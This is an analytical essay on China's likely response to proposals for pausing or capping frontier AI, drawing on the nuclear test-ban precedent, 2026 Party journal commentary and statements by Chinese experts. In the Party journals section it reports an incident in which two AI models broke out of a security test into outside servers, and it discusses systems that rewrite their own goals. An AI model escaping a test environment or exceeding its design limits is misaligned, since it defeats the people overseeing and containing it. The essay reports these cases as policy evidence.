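China's response to an American pause, or to any other offer, may depend on how far behind its developers are. Chinese officials object that limits would preserve a gap. If Chinese models caught up with American ones, China might accept limits because a freeze would no longer leave it behind, or reject them because it could hope to win. In either case, its officials might keep talking about containment and the right to develop AI, since this language helps China's standing with developing countries.

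The payoff model used above for leader-first restraint gives a rough idea of how catching up and hoping to win would affect China's interest in a freeze. In that model, a follower at 60 facing a leader at 100 preferred an immediate freeze to a race only if D, the harm from a catastrophe, exceeded 867. If both countries start at 100 and expect to finish the race level at 200, China's threshold falls to 667. If China expected to finish ahead, at 200 to 180, the threshold would be 733, and it would return to 867 only if China expected a lead of 60. On these invented numbers, the hope of winning by less than that cancels only part of the effect of catching up. But the American threshold rises from 600 to 667 when the two countries are level, because a freeze would no longer preserve an American lead.

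### The nuclear precedent

China has once before denounced a limit as a trick to keep it behind and later signed a stricter one. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Five days earlier the Chinese government had called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and accused the three of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly. China had not yet tested a bomb and could not test one underground, so joining the treaty would have prevented it from testing at all. The signatories had already exploded hundreds of bombs and could continue underground, and the United States conducted most of its tests after signing.

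The accusation was partly true. In an article in *International Security* (2000) based on declassified American documents, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found that President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting or preventing China's nuclear programme, by force if necessary. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Kennedy also wanted less radioactive fallout and a slower arms race, so he had both safety and containment in mind.

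China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It could have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its warheads, but it attacked the treaty as discriminatory and stayed out until March 1992. Nuclear capability alone can't explain that delay of more than two decades.

Diplomacy partly explains why China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the UN in 1971, joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980 and entered the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. It developed a group of diplomats and scientists who worked on arms control, and its economic opening gave it a reason to want foreign nuclear technology. Pressure increased after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which left the government isolated, and after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In June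 1991 France said it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. Within about two months, China announced that it would join too.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required China to give up more, because it also banned underground tests. China conducted six tests during the talks. Its negotiators wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions, such as those for large engineering works. This was in effect a development claim. They dropped it in June 1996 in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the exemption. They also feared that inspections would become a cover for spying, and secured a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve each inspection. China held its last test on 29 July and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

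When China signed the nuclear test ban, it had conducted 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and had perhaps 230 warheads against more than 10,000. It did have enough weapons to retaliate, and its last tests probably helped it finish smaller warheads for new missiles. Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that signing still involved some military sacrifice, and that Beijing signed largely because blocking the treaty would have damaged its image. Evan Medeiros gives more weight to American pressure in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a study of China's wider policy on the spread of weapons. China probably would not have accepted a ban before it had a working arsenal, but diplomacy and outside pressure determined when it signed.

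China's acceptance also had limits. Neither it nor the United States has ratified the 1996 treaty, which has never entered into force. China has also refused to join talks on limiting the number of warheads, in which it is still far behind. In July 2020, Fu Cong, who then ran the foreign ministry's arms-control department and later presented China's AI resolution at the UN, said China would be happy to take part "the next day" if the United States came down to China's level. He was demanding that the leading power restrain itself first. If Beijing reasoned about AI the same way, it might agree to ban a particular dangerous capability long before it accepted a cap that fixed the ratio of American to Chinese chips.

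Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn against leaning on this history in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They argue that comparing AI to nuclear technology overlooks how differently the two work, and that picturing a new Cold War leaves out every country except the two rivals. The first point matters most here, because a country that would have enough missiles left after an attack to retaliate can stop worrying about how many its rival has, while a country that sees AI as a source of growth has no obvious point at which it has enough. That makes a Chinese government near the frontier less likely to settle for second place in AI than it was in warheads.

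### What Party journals published in 2026

The warning about human survival in the *Qiushi* article of 16 November 2026 concerned an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post also gives two reasons for caution. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could just mean rapid progress.

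Earlier articles on the journal's website suggest how far the language had moved. On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, a *Qiushi* website commentary (2026), *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, took up Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The risks it listed were biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data. Five days later Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, discussed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face's servers. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, and wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

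Unlike Amodei, Zhong did not conclude from the incident that developers should slow down. Zhong argued that China should never refuse to develop AI, and should speed up governance while developing it. Zhong blamed the incident on America's habit of leaving AI to the market, and asked leading companies everywhere to be prudent, add guardrails and define what an AI agent may decide for itself. The article ended with the familiar objection to defining national security too broadly.

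Different authors wrote these pieces, and a website commentary carries less authority than an article in the journal, so the sequence may exaggerate the change. But the timing doesn't fit the idea that China worries more about AI as it catches up, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models was growing in November. An American accident seems a more likely cause of the change than Chinese progress.

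Another argument in the Chinese press would allow Beijing to take the danger of AI seriously and still keep developing it. Yu Yongjie (2026), in *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, a commentary for the Beijing Youth Daily, asks why anxiety about AI is high in the West and low in China. Yu answers that wealthy companies steer the government in America, whereas in China the state will correct any force that threatens the public's basic welfare. Yu doesn't call the fears groundless, but a reader who accepted this account would conclude that America needs to slow down and China doesn't, and would have no reason to think differently once Chinese models were the best in the world.

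Xi's own statements, including his repeated calls for human control of AI, fall between these positions. In a speech on 18 November, the day before he met Trump, he asked Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and welcomed the large numbers of new AI models and start-ups (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). He has not publicly connected human control with building more slowly.

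### "Development is paramount"

Chinese experts who advise the government made that separation explicit on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua University helped to organise. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He objected to restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that the experts wanted targeted safeguards instead.

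Despite his slogan, Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). These are nearly the same systems that Altman and Amodei say they are worried about. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, pointed out that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If Xue is right, a rule aimed only at such systems would have to take effect before anyone was sure it applied, which is much closer to a slowdown than Gao's remarks suggest.

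Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and urged mandatory incident reporting. The comparison supports more restraint than Gong may have intended, because regulators don't let an airliner carry passengers until it has passed their tests. The headline on Kanchwala's article calls the speakers "Chinese leaders", but they are academics and advisers, and Beijing could still overrule them and choose more restraint or less.

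The government has been vaguer. In September, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров* that Beijing saw no reason for a pause, but the site may have inferred this from the foreign ministry's general reply to Amodei.

### Laboratories that want self-improving AI

Chinese developers talk openly about building AI that improves itself. In June, Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this work. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out five stages towards AI that refines its own abilities without human involvement (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be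 "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

These plans support the prediction that China will race, but not everyone behind them dismisses the danger. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, regards self-improvement as a critical path to human-level AI but also says that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AI that matches people but not AI that far surpasses them. That would explain why they can discuss self-improvement so calmly.

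Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and concluded that they should build faster (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). If Xu is right about perception, Chinese developers would become more worried as their models improved. An AI agent that broke out of a test at DeepSeek would probably worry Beijing more than one that broke out at OpenAI. But American developers warned about the risks for years while they kept building, and Tang already sees some of the danger with less advanced models. Chinese developers with better models might come to share their American rivals' fears and keep building for the same reasons.

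A powerful Chinese model would also create problems for the Party at home. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines Beijing dealing with a wave of cyberattacks as it reaches the frontier, with officials torn between their AI ambitions and domestic security. A government so concerned with public order might quickly restrict such a model, but it could do so through its own rules, without an agreement with Washington.

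### Level models and unequal chips

Even if Chinese models caught up with American ones, the American chip rules might keep China well behind in compute. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in the Party periodical *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) concedes that other countries still control China's supply of high-end training chips. Yang counts China's electricity supply among its strengths and hopes that outside pressure will push its engineers towards a more efficient approach. That might produce equally good models, but with nine times China's compute, American companies could still run about nine times as many copies of a model that needed the same hardware.

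This advantage would matter more as AI took over research, and the United States might soon pull ahead again. China would therefore have the most reason to accept a capability ceiling when its models caught up, because it could expect to fall behind again without one, but the United States would then have the most reason to refuse. American companies would still have more AI at work in the economy under a ceiling, so Chinese officials could continue to say, correctly, that the limit preserved an American advantage, and they would probably ask for chips before signing.

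If China also solved its chip problem, it could connect large numbers of domestic chips to its abundant electricity and might expect to overtake the United States. The prediction that China will reject limits because it can win is strongest in that case, but it is weak while China's developers depend on hardware that Washington can withhold.

### Would other countries turn the charge on China?

The nuclear precedent suggests that some of them would. In 1996 India refused to sign the test ban that China had just accepted, calling it unequal. After India's own tests in May 1998, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to President Clinton that India had a nuclear-armed state on its borders, meaning China. The next month China, which had denounced the nuclear monopolists 35 years earlier, voted with the rest of the UN Security Council to urge India and Pakistan to join the Non-Proliferation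 Treaty and the test ban.

India is again the country most likely to call AI restraint a form of containment. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit on AI and pressed other countries to adopt it, Indian officials could make nearly the same arguments China makes now. Civil-society groups in developing countries already complain about the dominance of Chinese as well as American companies. If Beijing used its draft export controls on its most capable models to refuse a buyer, these groups would have a more specific complaint.

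Many other governments would have reasons to keep quiet. Members of WAICO expect training and equipment from China, and a country that can download a Chinese model for free has little to complain about. Beijing could keep much of this goodwill if it continued to release strong open-weight models. But a serious limit on dangerous AI would be most likely to restrict those same releases, so China might have to choose between the limit and its reputation as a generous supplier.

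Chinese officials would also have reason to keep accusing Washington of containment when China is near parity. The Chinese experts Qi quotes attribute American calls for a slowdown to anxiety that China is closing the gap. On that view, containment should intensify as China catches up, so even Chinese success would not refute the accusation.

### What to watch

The evidence from 2026 best fits the prediction that China would accept narrow limits on self-directing systems, refuse a general slowdown and keep invoking the right to develop. This is a guess, because China's developers are still behind and its government has not yet received a concrete offer. The table lists developments that would favour one prediction over the others.

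| Indicator | China accepts limits | China rejects them to win | China keeps the language for its standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI law | A regulator can halt training or a release | Duties cover content and misuse only | Promises of help abroad; nothing on frontier training |
| Self-improving AI | Laboratories need approval to pass a defined stage | The state gives them chips to go faster | Warnings at the UN, no rule at home |
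| Incident channel with Washington | Shared definitions and actual reports | Beijing leaves it unused | Praise in speeches, few reports |
| Offer of an equal cap with chip relief | A counter-offer with numbers | Refusal | Referral to the UN |
| China's strongest models | Common rules with Washington on access | Beijing keeps them at home | Open release to developing countries |
| Official wording once models are level | Less about containment | Less about containment | No change |

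Of these signs, a change in official wording is the easiest to observe but the least useful, since Chinese officials might stop calling AI restraint containment either because they had accepted limits or because they expected to win. Beijing's response to an equal cap on both countries would be far more informative, but nobody can observe it until Washington offers one.

China's AI law may provide evidence sooner. China has no comprehensive law on AI, but Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, Kanchwala notes. Its drafters could adopt the five stages in "The Last AI Built by Humans" and require a laboratory to get a regulator's approval before moving from one stage to the next. The incident channel is another early test. Gong wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Bessent and He Lifeng don't appear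 to have held a follow-up meeting about the channel in Shenzhen.
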